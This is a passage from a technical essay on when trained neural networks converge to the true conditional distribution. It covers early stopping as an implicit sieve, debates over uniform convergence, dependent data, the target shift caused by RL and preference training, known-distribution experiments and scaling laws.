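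The assumption also restricts the true function more than is apparent from the theorem. If $A$ stays fixed as the networks grow, every uniform limit of these networks satisfies the same bounds and is therefore analytic. This means the networks cannot approach a true function with only two derivatives. Even if the true function is analytic, the hidden constant can be huge. With 100 inputs, the proof needs 4,950 derivatives to convert average error into largest error with an exponent of 0.99 instead of 1. The bounds on those derivatives contribute a factor of about $10^{183}$ to the constant, even if $A = 1$.

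In simulations, smooth units reduced the largest error. Ding and colleagues fitted small networks to a regression function of eight inputs with heavy-tailed noise, using the Huber loss, which limits the influence of outliers. When they increased the sample from 512 to 2,048 points in one setting, the root mean square error of the ReLU networks fell from 0.69 to 0.29, but their largest error fell only from 2.09 to 1.51. For SiLU networks with residual connections, which add each block's input to its output, the root mean square error fell from 0.62 to 0.22 and the largest error from 2.01 to 1.01. These largest errors are maxima over 10,000 random inputs, a sample that would miss an error spike confined to a region of probability 0.00001 about nine times out of ten.

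## Does real training satisfy the assumptions?

The convergence theorem assumes that training nearly minimises the sample risk over the class, and that sample risk stays close to true risk for every model in the class. These assumptions cannot both hold when labels are noisy and the network can memorise its data, because the models that nearly minimise sample risk then have a sample risk far below their true risk. The same is true of the histograms with $n^2$ cells.

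Modern networks are often this large. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) cites experiments by Zhang and colleagues in which practical deep networks easily fitted random data. For such a network, a proof based on the uniform law has to use a smaller class, made up of the models that training reaches.

### Stationary points

Training usually uses gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the sample risk fastest. Chen allows any optimiser whose excess sample risk vanishes quickly enough, but general guarantees for gradient descent are weaker. For example, Majumdar and colleagues prove consistency for exact minimisers, but they prove only that the limit points of their training algorithm are stationary, meaning the gradient is zero there.

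A stationary point can be a poor model. One example is a network with one hidden layer of tanh units whose weights are all zero, with a constant term in the output that matches the overall fraction of 1s in the sample. A small change to only the output weights has no effect because the hidden units output zero, and a change to only the inner weights has no effect because the output weights are zero. In the running example, this network predicts about 1/2 everywhere, and its average KL stays near 0.062 however large the sample is. Random starting weights avoid this particular point, but that does not prove that training ends near a minimum.

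### Early stopping as an implicit sieve

For a simple model, we can prove that stopping gradient descent early gives consistency. Let the log-odds of label 1 be $w\cdot\phi(x)$, where $\phi(x)$ is a fixed feature vector with Euclidean norm at most 1, such as the scaled outputs of a random hidden layer. Gradient descent starts at $w = 0$ and takes $t$ steps of size $\lambda \le 4$. We call $T = \lambda t$ the training time.

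Each step lowers the sample risk by at least $\lambda/2$ times the squared length of the gradient. The sample risk starts at $\log 2$ and cannot fall below zero, so the squared lengths of all the steps add up to at most $2\lambda\log 2$. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, whatever the sample,

$$\|w_t\| \le \sqrt{2T\log 2}.$$

The training time thus confines the weights to a ball. Over a ball of radius $B$, a standard bound says that the largest excess of true risk over sample risk is at most $2B/\sqrt n$ in expectation. Since the sample risk is a convex function of $w$, gradient descent also comes within $\|w^*\|^2/(2T)$ of the sample risk of any fixed weights $w^*$. Together, these facts give

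$$\mathbb{E}[R(w_t)] \le R(w^*) + \frac{\|w^*\|^2}{2T} + 2\sqrt{\frac{2T\log 2}{n}}.$$

The training time $T$ plays the same role as the number of cells in a histogram: it must grow without limit, but more slowly than $n$. If it does, and some weights $w^*$ bring the risk as close as we like to the conditional entropy, the average KL goes to zero. The number of features does not appear in the bound, so it may be far larger than $n$. With $\|w^*\| = 5$ and a million data points, the sum of the last two terms is smallest at $T \approx 480$, where it is 0.078.

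Early stopping is therefore an implicit sieve, because it restricts the class through the training procedure instead of a list of permitted models. Weight decay has a similar effect. If training minimises the sample risk plus $\tfrac{\mu}{2}\|w\|^2$, the minimiser satisfies $\|w\| \le \sqrt{2\log 2/\mu}$, so $1/\mu$ takes the place of $T$.

To use an implicit sieve in a proof for another model, we have to show that:

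- with probability tending to 1, the trained model lies in a set that does not depend on the sample;
- over this set, the largest excess of true risk over sample risk goes to zero;
- the trained model's sample risk is at most a vanishing amount above that of some comparison model, chosen without the sample, whose average KL goes to zero.

The trained model only has to match the comparison model on the sample, not come near the minimum over all networks of its size, so the two assumptions no longer conflict. These conditions give convergence in average KL but not in uniform KL, because the log-densities may not stay relatively compact as the radius of the ball grows.

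### What theorems prove for shallow networks

*Early-stopped neural networks are consistent* (Ji, Li and Telgarsky, 2021) proves such a result for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, two labels and log loss. Gradient descent trains the weights into the hidden units and leaves the output weights at their random starting values. The inputs must be bounded, but the distribution is otherwise arbitrary, so $p(1|x)$ may be discontinuous or equal zero. The average KL of the trained network goes to zero almost surely.

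The proof can use an argument like the one above because a very wide network is almost a linear function of its weights while they stay close to their starting values. The comparison model is an infinitely wide network with random features. Ji and colleagues fix it before drawing the data or the starting weights, so the same model works for every sample size and width.

Their schedule uses $n^{1-\xi}/8$ steps and $n^{40(1-\xi)/3}$ hidden units, for any $\xi$ between 0 and 1. For a fixed comparison model, the optimisation error is of order $n^{-(1-\xi)}$, and the generalisation error is of order $n^{-\xi/2}$ up to logarithms. They balance at $\xi = 2/3$, where both are of order $n^{-1/3}$. With a million data points, this schedule has about 12 steps and $5\times10^{26}$ hidden units. (It follows that an excess risk of $\varepsilon$ takes about $\varepsilon^{-3}$ data points when the best stopping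 distance is unknown, not $\varepsilon^{-2}$ as one of their remarks states.)

The required width falls from $\varepsilon^{-40/3}$ to $\varepsilon^{-8}$ if we know how far from the starting weights to stop. It is also smaller if the labels are almost noiseless, in which case it depends only on the size of the comparison model's weights.

### What theorems prove for deep networks

Kohler (2025), in *On the rate of convergence of an over-parametrized deep neural network*, studies deep networks that sum the outputs of many small subnetworks. Gradient descent trains all the weights under squared loss. Kohler proves that the weights stay bounded during training. This bounds the network's derivatives, which limits the covering number of the reachable functions, so gradient descent provably imposes an implicit sieve.

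The theorem requires independent data, bounded inputs, and outputs that rarely take extreme values. If the target has smoothness $p$ (roughly, $p$ bounded derivatives) and $d$ inputs, the mean squared error is of order $n^{-2p/(2p+d)+\epsilon}$ for any $\epsilon > 0$, which is almost the best possible rate. With labels 0 and 1, the target is $p(1|x)$, so the theorem also covers classification. If the root mean square error is $e \le 1/2$, clipping the predictions to lie between $e$ and $1-e$ makes the average KL at most $8e$.

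The network sizes are again enormous. For one input and a target with bounded slope, the theorem requires more than $n^{186}$ subnetworks, and the number of steps grows almost like the cube of that number.

Kohler, Krzyżak and Molinero Römer (2026), in *Learning of deep neural network regression estimates using gradient descent with pruning*, lower the width requirement to more than $n^{26}$ for the same target and remove $\epsilon$ from the rate, leaving only a logarithmic factor. Before training, they delete most connections at random, so that each unit beyond the first hidden layer keeps only $r$ incoming connections. They choose the step sizes from the data, with a total training time between 1 and 2.

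Their simulations use a width of 2,000, four layers and $r = 8$, with 100 to 400 data points. For this depth and $r$, the theorem would require a width above $n^{32{,}778}$. The simulated target also has a jump, which the theorem does not allow. The pruned network still did almost as well as a smoothing spline, and the theorem does not explain why.

The simulations support the view that training time acts as a sieve. With 100 data points, the median squared error was 0.0095 for a training time of 0.1, 0.0065 for 0.5 and 0.0086 for 1. Kohler and colleagues describe training time as a smoothing parameter and choose it using held-out data in later simulations.

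These proofs reveal little about the features a network learns. Kohler's rate still holds if gradient descent trains only the output weights and leaves the others at their random starting values. The analysis by Ji and colleagues also covers only training before feature learning begins. When the target is built from functions of a few variables each, exact least squares over deep networks can achieve a rate that does not depend on the total number of inputs. It is not known whether gradient descent can do the same without the network size or the number of steps growing exponentially with the sample size.

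### Training past the stopping point

Once a network classifies every training point correctly, further training on log loss pushes its predicted probabilities towards 0 and 1. With noisy labels, some of these confident predictions are wrong, and the true risk rises. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (2025) compares early-stopped gradient descent with gradient descent run to its limit, in logistic regression with more parameters than data points. The early-stopped version is consistent in log loss, and its predicted probabilities converge to the true ones.

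Ji and colleagues prove that fitting every training label is harmful when there is only one input variable, provided the classifier predicts a single label between two neighbouring points that share it. In the running example, about 13% of the gaps between neighbouring inputs lie between two points that both have the less likely label. The classifier must predict that label throughout these gaps, so its error rate in the limit of large samples is at least 37.8%, compared with the optimal 35%. Ji and colleagues do not rule out that such classifiers perform well with many input variables.

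### Can uniform convergence explain why large networks work?

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, argue that a uniform law can fail even over the set of models that training reaches. A linear classifier illustrates the problem. The label $y$ is $-1$ or $1$ with equal probability. One input coordinate equals $y/\sqrt{2n}$, and the other $100n$ coordinates form a random noise vector of length about 1. The classifier's weight vector is the sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by its label. One gradient step from zero gives a multiple of this sum.

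A prediction is correct when the classifier's score times the true label is positive. On new data this product is about 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.1, so the classifier is almost always right. On a training point it is about 1.5, because the point's own noise adds 1.

Reversing the sign of the noise in every training input gives a mirrored sample that is just as probable as the original, but the classifier's result on it is about $0.5 - 1 = -0.5$, so nearly every prediction is wrong. Likewise, a classifier trained on the mirrored sample is almost perfect on new data but wrong on nearly all of the original sample. So for almost every sample, the set of classifiers that training can produce includes one with a true error near 0 and a sample error near 1. Removing classifiers that are inaccurate on new data does not help, because this one is accurate on new data.

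Nagarajan and Kolter prove failures of this type for a linear classifier, a wide ReLU network and an infinitely wide network with exponential units. Even when the class contains only trained classifiers with true error at most $\varepsilon$, the best two-sided uniform bound is at least about $1-\varepsilon$.

They also trained five-layer networks on images of handwritten digits. With $m$ training images, the test error fell like $m^{-0.43}$, but the distance of the weights from their starting values grew at least as fast as $m^{0.4}$. Published error bounds that depend on norms like this distance grew at least as fast as $m^{0.68}$. The bounds behaved better with larger batches per training step.

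These results concern classification error. A two-sided law is stronger than consistency requires, because the risk decomposition only requires that the trained model's true risk is not much higher than its sample risk. In the example, the mirrored classifier's true error is far lower than its sample error, which this condition allows. But a one-sided bound over a set from which we have already removed the inaccurate classifiers would be circular, since accuracy is what we want to prove. Nagarajan and Kolter do not rule out that uniform convergence works with explicit regularisation such as weight decay.

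In classical theory, a class is learnable for every distribution only if a uniform law holds. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* explains that this does not contradict Nagarajan and Kolter, who consider particular algorithms on particular distributions.

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, reply that a uniform law can still do part of the work. They apply it to a surrogate $s$, a second model related to the trained model $\hat q$, and split the gap between true and sample risk:

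$$R(\hat q) - R_n(\hat q) = \big[R(\hat q)-R(s)\big] + \big[R(s)-R_n(s)\big] + \big[R_n(s)-R_n(\hat q)\big].$$

Only the middle bracket needs a uniform law, over a class that contains the surrogate. The earlier model, which copies the sampled labels at the sampled inputs and equals the truth everywhere else, has sample risk 0 and true risk 0.631, so no class that contains it can satisfy a uniform law. With the truth as surrogate, the first bracket is 0, the middle one goes to 0, and the last one goes to 0.631, so the whole gap comes from the memorised labels.

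Negrea and colleagues apply this idea to linear regression with more features than data points, where the estimator is the shortest coefficient vector that fits the training data exactly. Bartlett and colleagues had shown that its risk approaches the noise variance $\sigma^2$, the lowest possible value, under a "benign" condition on the variances of the features. The gap between true and sample risk is then about $\sigma^2$, because the sample risk is zero. Negrea and colleagues show that a uniform bound that covers the trained model with probability above 2/3 cannot stay below $1.5\sigma^2$ in large samples.

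Their surrogate is the shortest vector that fits the same data with the noise removed from the outputs. Nobody can compute it without knowing the truth, but the proof only needs it to exist. The surrogates satisfy a uniform law under the benign condition. (The first version of the paper claimed this under a slightly weaker condition, which the authors withdrew after a reader found an error.)

Each method still requires a separate argument for the first bracket, which is the effect of the noise on the trained model's true risk. A uniform law over the reachable models is therefore sufficient but not necessary for consistency.

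### Dependent data

Successive measurements of a patient, or successive sentences in a document, are not independent. The proofs of the uniform law above use independence, although the risk decomposition does not. Chen's general theorem assumes only that the data are stationary (their joint distribution does not change over time) and ergodic (long-run averages converge to expectations). Under these assumptions, the covering argument used for independent data still gives a uniform law if all the classes lie in one relatively compact set of log-densities.

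Stationarity alone is not enough for consistency. Suppose a single coin toss determines whether $p(1|x)$ is $0.2+0.6x$ or $0.8-0.6x$ for the whole data set. The sequence is stationary but not ergodic, and ERM converges to whichever rule was selected, not to the average of the two, which is 1/2 at every input.

For classes that outgrow every compact set, we need to know how quickly the dependence between data points decays as they get further apart. Data are exponentially beta-mixing if knowing the past changes the probabilities of events $s$ steps ahead by at most a constant times $e^{-cs}$ on average, for some $c > 0$. One example is a series where each value is 0.71 times the previous one plus independent noise. Data points about $(\log n)^2$ steps apart are almost independent, so we can split the sample into $(\log n)^2$ interleaved series and apply the bounds for independent data to each.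 With 10,000 data points, each series has about 118, but convergence is slower by at most a logarithmic factor.

In 1998, Chen and Shen derived rates for stationary beta-mixing data. Like White and Wooldridge's consistency theorem, their result assumes that an optimiser finds a near-minimiser. *Estimation of a regression function from dependent data* (Kohler, Krzyżak and Molinero Römer, 2026) extends Kohler's rate for gradient descent to exponentially beta-mixing data. If the inputs lie on a surface of lower dimension $d^*$, the rate depends on $d^*$ instead of $d$. For one input and a target with bounded slope, the 2026 theorem requires more than $n^{106}$ subnetworks. It also assumes that the test point is independent of the training data, so it does not directly cover forecasting the next value of the same series.

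### Repeated passes over one data set

Training for several passes over a corpus does not add data. The sample risk is still an average over the same $n$ data points, so more passes only increase the training time. Duplicates do not add data either. If every document appears ten times, a corpus of $n$ documents has the same sample risk as its $n/10$ distinct documents.

A single pass has an advantage, because every data point is new when the optimiser uses it. The expected gradient is then the gradient of the true risk, so no uniform law is necessary. In the linear model with fixed features, take one step of size $\lambda$ per data point and average the weights over the pass to get $\bar w$. Convexity gives

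$$\mathbb{E}[R(\bar w)] \le R(w^*) + \frac{\|w^*\|^2}{2\lambda n} + \frac{\lambda}{2}.$$

The best step size is $\lambda = \|w^*\|/\sqrt n$, and the last two terms then sum to $\|w^*\|/\sqrt n$. With $\|w^*\| = 5$ and a million data points, this sum is 0.005, compared with 0.078 in the bound for early stopping. The argument works only for the first pass, because from the second pass on the weights already depend on the data points the optimiser uses. It also relies on convexity, which deep networks lack.

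### Sources that change over time

If only the distribution of inputs changes over time, the true $p(y|x)$ still minimises the average risk. If $p(y|x)$ itself changes, ERM over a rich class converges at each input $x$ to an average of the old and new $p(y|x)$, weighted by how much of the data at $x$ came from each. Suppose the probability of label 1 is 0.2 for the first three quarters of the data and 0.6 for the last quarter. The fitted model approaches 0.3, and its KL divergence from the current distribution is about 0.19. More data in the same proportions does not reduce this error.

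The mix of training data may never converge. If two sources alternate and each stretch is twice as long as the last, the first source's share of the data swings between about one third and two thirds forever, and the fitted model swings with it. Adding the date as an input separates the old rule from the new one, but every future date is then later than any date in the training data.

### Training for a different objective

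Changing the loss function does not always change the limit. The true $p(y|x)$ minimises expected log loss, expected squared error and the expected density power divergence, a loss that Majumdar and colleagues use because it is less sensitive to mislabelled data.

Other kinds of training do change the limit. Cotterell describes psycholinguists who fine-tune language models on the time people take to read each word. In one 2026 case, the fine-tuned models reproduced the slowdown that occurs when a sentence misleads readers about its grammar, which standard models underestimate. But these models are trained to predict reading times, so there is no reason for them to converge to the distribution of the corpus.

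Reinforcement learning after pretraining also changes the target. A common version rewards a model $q$ for good answers and penalises it for moving away from the pretrained model $q_0$. At each input $x$, it maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\|q_0),$$

where $r$ is the reward and $\beta > 0$ sets the strength of the penalty. Define

$$q^*(y|x) = \frac{q_0(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} q_0(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

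Substituting $r = \beta\log(q^*Z/q_0)$ turns the objective into $\beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\|q^*)$. The maximum is therefore at $q = q^*$, which differs from $q_0$ unless all possible answers have the same reward.

Suppose pretraining has found the true distribution, which gives one answer probability 0.7 and another 0.3. If the first answer has reward 0, the second has reward 1 and $\beta = 0.5$, the probability of the second answer rises to 0.76. The KL divergence from the true distribution to the new model is about 0.47. Without the penalty, the optimal model always gives the second answer, and the divergence is infinite.

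Preference training uses pairs of answers, each labelled with the one a rater preferred. With log loss, the consistency theorem can still apply, but the conditional distribution it covers is now the probability that a rater prefers one answer to the other. In direct preference optimisation, a popular method, the model's log-odds for this preference are $\beta$ times the difference in $\log(q/q_0)$ between the two answers. If the raters' true log-odds equal the difference in reward, a model that predicts every preference probability correctly must equal $q^*$. Such a model has converged to the raters' true preference probabilities, but not to the distribution of its pretraining text.

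## What do experiments with a known true distribution show?

A trained model's average KL divergence from the true distribution is its true risk minus the conditional entropy, so nobody can measure it without knowing the entropy, which is unknown for human text. Researchers therefore construct a distribution, draw training data from it and compare the trained network with that distribution.

Kar (2026), in *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens*, used an artificial language of 2,048 tokens, in which the next token depends only on the current one. Kar trained a small network on about 520,000 pairs of successive tokens, with seven different optimiser settings. In every run, the test loss minus the measured KL is between 3.37 and 3.38, so the runs give nearly the same estimate of the language's entropy. The lowest average KL was 0.094. About 33,000 free parameters define the language.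 With the correct formula, maximum likelihood would have a KL of about $1/(2n)$ per parameter, where $n$ is the number of training pairs, or roughly 0.03 in total on the same data.

### Does the error fall with data and model size?

More data and larger networks reduce the error, but often more slowly than a simple method that uses the structure of the true distribution. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, trained transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, on random walks over a random graph with 8,192 nodes. Each step goes from the current node to one of its neighbours, all equally likely, and a two-layer transformer predicts the next node. For a network of fixed size, the gap between the test loss and its large-data limit shrinks like $D^{-0.75}$, where $D$ is the number of training tokens. For a fixed amount of data, the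 gap between the test loss and its large-network limit shrinks roughly like $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of parameters.

Barkeshli and colleagues compare this with estimating each transition probability by counting, which has an excess loss of order $1/D$ if the counts are smoothed. Without smoothing, the expected log loss is infinite. Ten times as much data therefore reduces the excess loss tenfold for smoothed counting, but only 5.6-fold for the transformer. When the data came from a model of English web text in which each token depends only on the one before, the transformer's exponent was 0.55, which means a 3.5-fold reduction. Counting has an advantage because it uses only the last token, whereas the transformer has to learn that earlier tokens are irrelevant.

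Svete, Borenstein and colleagues (2024), in *Can Transformers Learn n-gram Language Models?*, had already found that the structure of the truth decides which method does better. In an $n$-gram model, the next symbol depends only on the previous $n-1$ symbols. They generated random models with $n = 6$ and trained on 50,000 strings from each. In some models every history had its own arbitrary distribution, while in others all histories shared a small set of parameters. The table gives the average KL per string:

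| Symbols | Possible histories | Counting, arbitrary | Transformer, arbitrary | Counting, shared | Transformer, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32,768 | 3.0 | 67.1 | 2.4 | 4.6 |
| 12 | 248,832 | 17.3 | 78.0 | 2.5 | 2.8 |
| 16 | 1,048,576 | 50.4 | 86.4 | 3.1 | 3.7 |

Counting does about equally well in both cases only with 8 symbols, though the paper's text states this without that restriction. Transformers overtook counting when the models were larger and had shared parameters. With 256 symbols and $n = 12$, the KL was 34 for transformers and 90 for counting. A simpler network that uses only the last $n-1$ symbols did best, with a KL of 11.

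In theory, some transformer can represent any $n$-gram model exactly. But an arbitrary model with 16 symbols has about 17 million free probabilities, so a small network has a large approximation error.

In *What Languages are Easy to Language-Model?*, Borenstein, Svete and colleagues (2024) trained 15,000 recurrent networks, which read a string one symbol at a time, and 15,000 transformers on strings from 2,100 random probabilistic automata. Such an automaton has finitely many states, and its current state determines the distribution of the next symbol. The average KL per string was about 8.7 for the recurrent networks and 13.5 for the transformers. Networks with a larger hidden state had a lower average KL.

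The study also proves that a network needs a hidden state with at least $R$ dimensions to match the automaton exactly. Here $R$ is the rank of the matrix of the automaton's log-probabilities, with one column per state. In the experiments, a higher rank went with a higher KL divergence. All the training sets had 20,000 strings, so the study does not show the effect of more data.

Longer strings also had a higher KL, partly because the KL of a string adds up the errors on its symbols. In an extreme case from *Unraveling Syntax* (2025), a model that ignores context has a KL of $C/(2p-1)$ on one kind of grammar, and this goes to infinity as $p$ falls to 1/2. The factor $1/(2p-1)$ is the expected number of steps in a process where each symbol ends with probability $p$ and otherwise splits in two. *Information Locality as an Inductive Bias for Neural Language Models* (2025) avoids the effect of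 length by measuring KL per symbol on 225 automata. *Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks* (2026) splits the KL by the automaton's state, which shows where the errors occur.

### Which inputs have the largest errors?

The error varies across inputs. Zucchet, Lee and Linderman (2026), in *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity*, trained a transformer with 4 million parameters on 100 million tokens from a 3-gram model of short children's stories. They knew the true distribution of the next word after every pair of words, and measured its ambiguity by the exponential of its entropy, which equals $k$ when $k$ words are equally likely. Among equally frequent contexts, the KL was higher for the more ambiguous ones.

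The network typically gave probability to words that could not come next. If it gives them a total probability $m$, the KL is at least $-\log(1-m)$. In a context where the KL is 0.5, the network can therefore put up to 39% of its probability on impossible words.

Longer training and more parameters reduced the error about equally at all levels of ambiguity. Enlarging the vectors the network uses to represent contexts and training on the full true distribution instead of sampled words each helped mainly in ambiguous contexts.

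Zucchet and colleagues explain part of the pattern with a calculation for a single context. Suppose that $k$ of $d$ tokens are equally likely and the others impossible, and that gradient descent on the expected loss starts from equal probabilities for all $d$ tokens. After a long training time $t$, the KL is about

$$\frac{k(d-k)}{td}.$$

With 50,000 tokens, the KL is about 100 times as large for a context with 100 possible continuations as for a context with one.

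Borenstein and colleagues found the opposite, that networks learn automata with higher entropy more easily. The formula may explain this too, because its value starts to fall once $k$ exceeds $d/2$ and reaches zero at $k = d$, where the network's starting point is already correct. Their automata have at most 16 symbols, all of them possible in every state, so high entropy means the distributions are close to uniform.

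For real text, Zucchet and colleagues compared OLMo-2 1B, a language model with 1 billion parameters, with a 13-billion-parameter model from the same family, which they used in place of the true distribution. The KL divergence between the two models was again higher in more ambiguous contexts. This comparison shows where the two models differ, but it doesn't measure how far either is from the true distribution of text.

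LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, studied how well language models estimate the probabilities of rare sentences. They used a trained language model, GPT-2 medium, as the true distribution because they could compute its exact probability for any sentence. Networks trained on a million of its sentences gave new sentences from it too little probability on average. An average shortfall in log-probability is inevitable, because the average log-ratio of model to true probability on such sentences is minus the KL divergence. But the shortfall was largest for rare sentences, and the missing probability went partly to malformed ones. Length may partly explain the larger shortfall for rare sentences, since they tend to be longer and log-ratios add up over tokens.

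LeBrun and colleagues used up to 30 million sentences, adding 500,000 at a time. The error fell at first and then seemed to level off. Approximation error cannot be the reason, at least for the network with the same architecture as the true model. The error may still have been falling slowly, since an error proportional to $n^{-1/2}$ falls by less than 1% between the 59th and the 60th addition.

The optimiser can also cause errors on rare tokens. Adam, the usual choice for language models, divides each component of the gradient by a running average of its recent size. This average is largest just after a rare token appears, so it shrinks the step that raises the token's probability. The many small steps that lower the probability come later, when the average has fallen.

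When trained with Adam, Kar's network typically assigned tokens that appeared less than once in 20 batches a probability of about a fifteenth of their true frequency, compared with 80% when trained with ordinary stochastic gradient descent. The average KL divergence was 0.228 with Adam and 0.094 with gradient descent. Giving Adam a longer memory removed almost all of the bias against rare tokens but only reduced the KL divergence to 0.159, so this bias does not explain the whole difference between the two optimisers.

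Kar derives the size of the bias for a version of Adam without momentum, in a model that has no inputs. Let $\kappa$ be the number of steps between a token's appearances divided by the length of the optimiser's memory. If the appearances are evenly spaced, the model's probability settles at

$$\frac{\kappa}{2(e^{\kappa/2}-1)}$$

times the true frequency, which is 77% for $\kappa = 1$ and 22% for $\kappa = 5$. Smaller steps do not change this limit, so training can settle away from the minimum however long it lasts. With millions of tokens per batch, as in the pretraining of large models, $\kappa$ exceeds 1 only for extremely rare tokens.

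### Simulators

Scientific simulators generate an observation $x$ from parameters $\theta$, such as the masses of two merging black holes. In simulation-based inference, researchers draw parameters from a prior distribution, run the simulator, and train a network with log loss to predict the parameters from the observation. The network then estimates the posterior distribution $p(\theta|x)$. This setting fits the convergence theorem unusually well, because the parameter-observation pairs are independent and only computing time limits their number.

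The true posterior is usually impossible to compute, even though the simulator is known, so researchers often measure coverage instead of KL. If a model assigns 95% probability to a region, the region should contain the true parameters in 95% of simulations. Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues (2021) found in *A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?* that every method they tested could be overconfident, producing regions that contained the true parameters too rarely.

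Poor coverage implies a minimum average KL. For example, if 95% regions contain the true parameters in only 80% of simulations, the average KL is at least

$$0.8\log\frac{0.8}{0.95}+0.2\log\frac{0.2}{0.05}\approx 0.14.$$

Good coverage does not imply a small KL. A model that ignores the observation and always returns the prior has perfect coverage.

Hermans and colleagues found that averaging the posteriors of several networks produced a more reliable posterior. Since $-\log$ is convex, the KL of the averaged posterior is never higher than the networks' average KL.

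*AI for Science* (2023) describes a later method, balanced neural ratio estimation, which is designed to err towards caution by giving wider posteriors. It trains a classifier to distinguish matching pairs of parameters and observations from shuffled ones. The balance condition is that the classifier's average outputs on the two kinds of pair sum to 1. The exact classifier satisfies this condition, so imposing it does not prevent convergence to the truth. *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (2026), a thesis that builds on the work of Hermans and colleagues, argues that perfect posteriors are unattainable and that avoiding overconfidence is a more realistic goal. An overconfident posterior can lead scientists to reject the true parameters, whereas an underconfident one mostly leaves them less certain than they could be.

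### Scaling laws as a sieve decomposition

For human text, researchers can measure only the loss, but they have done so for many sizes of model and data set. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a formula now known as the Chinchilla law:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^\alpha} + \frac{B}{D^\beta}.$$

*Active Budget Allocation for Efficient Scaling Law Estimation via Surrogate-Guided Pruning* (2026) notes that Hoffmann and colleagues interpreted $E$ as the entropy of natural text. On this reading, $A/N^\alpha$ resembles the approximation error of a sieve, and $B/D^\beta$ resembles its estimation error.

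Their original fit had $E = 1.69$. In 2024, Besiroglu and colleagues extracted the data from the paper and refitted the law. Barkeshli and colleagues used the same data and obtained $E = 1.82$, $\alpha = 0.35$ and $\beta = 0.37$. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, both fits give a model term of about 0.08, but the data term is 0.16 in the original fit and 0.07 in the new one. If $E$ were the entropy, the model's average KL per token would be 0.25 under the original fit and 0.16 under the new one.

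The law can also be used to divide a computing budget $C$, which is about $6ND$ operations. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) states that the best model size grows as $C^{\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}$ and the best amount of data as $C^{\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)}$. This division balances the two errors, much as choosing the number of bins does for a histogram.

*Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (2026) gives a more recent fit with smaller exponents, $\alpha = 0.205$ and $\beta = 0.236$. With the best allocation, the loss above $E$ falls like $C^{-0.11}$, so halving this excess loss takes about 560 times as much computation. The fit starts from estimates of the best allocation at each compute budget. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* reports systematic biases in the standard method for estimating that allocation, which fits parabolas to runs with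 equal budgets.

The Chinchilla law differs from a true sieve decomposition because its data term does not depend on the model size $N$, whereas a histogram's estimation error $k/(2n)$ grows with the number of cells $k$. Under the law, a larger model therefore always has a lower loss. The data term also includes optimisation error, because training usually makes only one pass over the data, so fewer tokens mean fewer or smaller training batches.

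Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, tested whether the effects of model size and data are really separate. In 404 training runs, they found that additional data reduced the loss more for larger models. The histogram behaves in the same way, since more data reduces $k/(2n)$ most when $k$ is large. They propose the law

$$L(N,D) = E + \left(\frac{A}{N^\alpha}+\frac{B}{D^\beta}\right)^s,$$

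which is the Chinchilla law when $s = 1$. In a second set of runs, they used both laws to predict the losses of three larger models. The average error was 0.7% for the new law and 5.2% for the Chinchilla law. On the first data set, the corresponding errors were 2.3% and 2.5%. Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models*, also found that laws with such an interaction work particularly well for models trained on unusually little or unusually much data. If $s$ is not 1, the loss above $E$ is no longer the sum of an approximation error and an estimation error.

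### Why a fitted E does not establish the entropy

The constant $E$ is an extrapolation, so it depends on the formula fitted. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) fitted two laws to the same 117 runs on computer code. The Chinchilla law gave $E = 0.22$, with an average error of 1.03%. A more flexible law fitted better, with an error of 0.82%, but its limit was practically zero. This would implausibly mean that every token of code is predictable from the tokens before it.

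Experiments over a finite range cannot exclude a term that vanishes very slowly. For example, $0.5D^{-0.02}$ goes to zero, but it falls only from 0.33 to 0.29 as $D$ grows from a billion to a trillion tokens. A fit over that range would include most of it in $E$.

$E$ can also exceed the entropy if the networks never become rich enough, as they grow, to approximate the true distribution. Barkeshli and colleagues obtained $E = 2.80$ for two-layer transformers that process only 100 tokens of web text at a time. The loss of such a network, however large, cannot fall below the entropy given those tokens, although earlier text might allow better predictions. Random walks would allow a direct test of such extrapolations because their entropy can be calculated exactly. On the graph with 8,192 nodes, it is about 2.60, the average logarithm of the number of neighbours, weighted by how often the walk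 visits each node.

*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) fitted the Chinchilla law to about 700 runs and found that $E$ also varied with the training mixture of web and synthetic text. If the test text is the same for all mixtures, its entropy is the same too, so at least some of the fitted values of $E$ must include a permanent KL divergence from the test distribution to the model.

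Measured losses give an upper bound on the entropy of text, because no model's expected loss on fresh text can be lower than the entropy. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) extrapolates from published models to estimate an entropy of $E = 0.593$ bits per byte. Kimi-K2-Base had the lowest loss of these models, at 0.638. DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base had a loss of 0.682, so its average KL would be 0.089 bits per byte if the entropy were 0.593, but 0.044 if the entropy were 0.638.

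Even an exact value of the entropy would give only the average KL, which barely changes when the KL is large only on rare inputs. The law of Videau and colleagues typically predicts the loss of a held-out run to within about 0.4%, or 0.01 if the loss is 2.5. Contexts with a total probability of 0.001 could each have a KL of 10 and together add only 0.01 to the loss. A falling loss curve therefore gives no information about uniform KL. When the true distribution is known, researchers can compute the KL for each context, as Zucchet and colleagues did.
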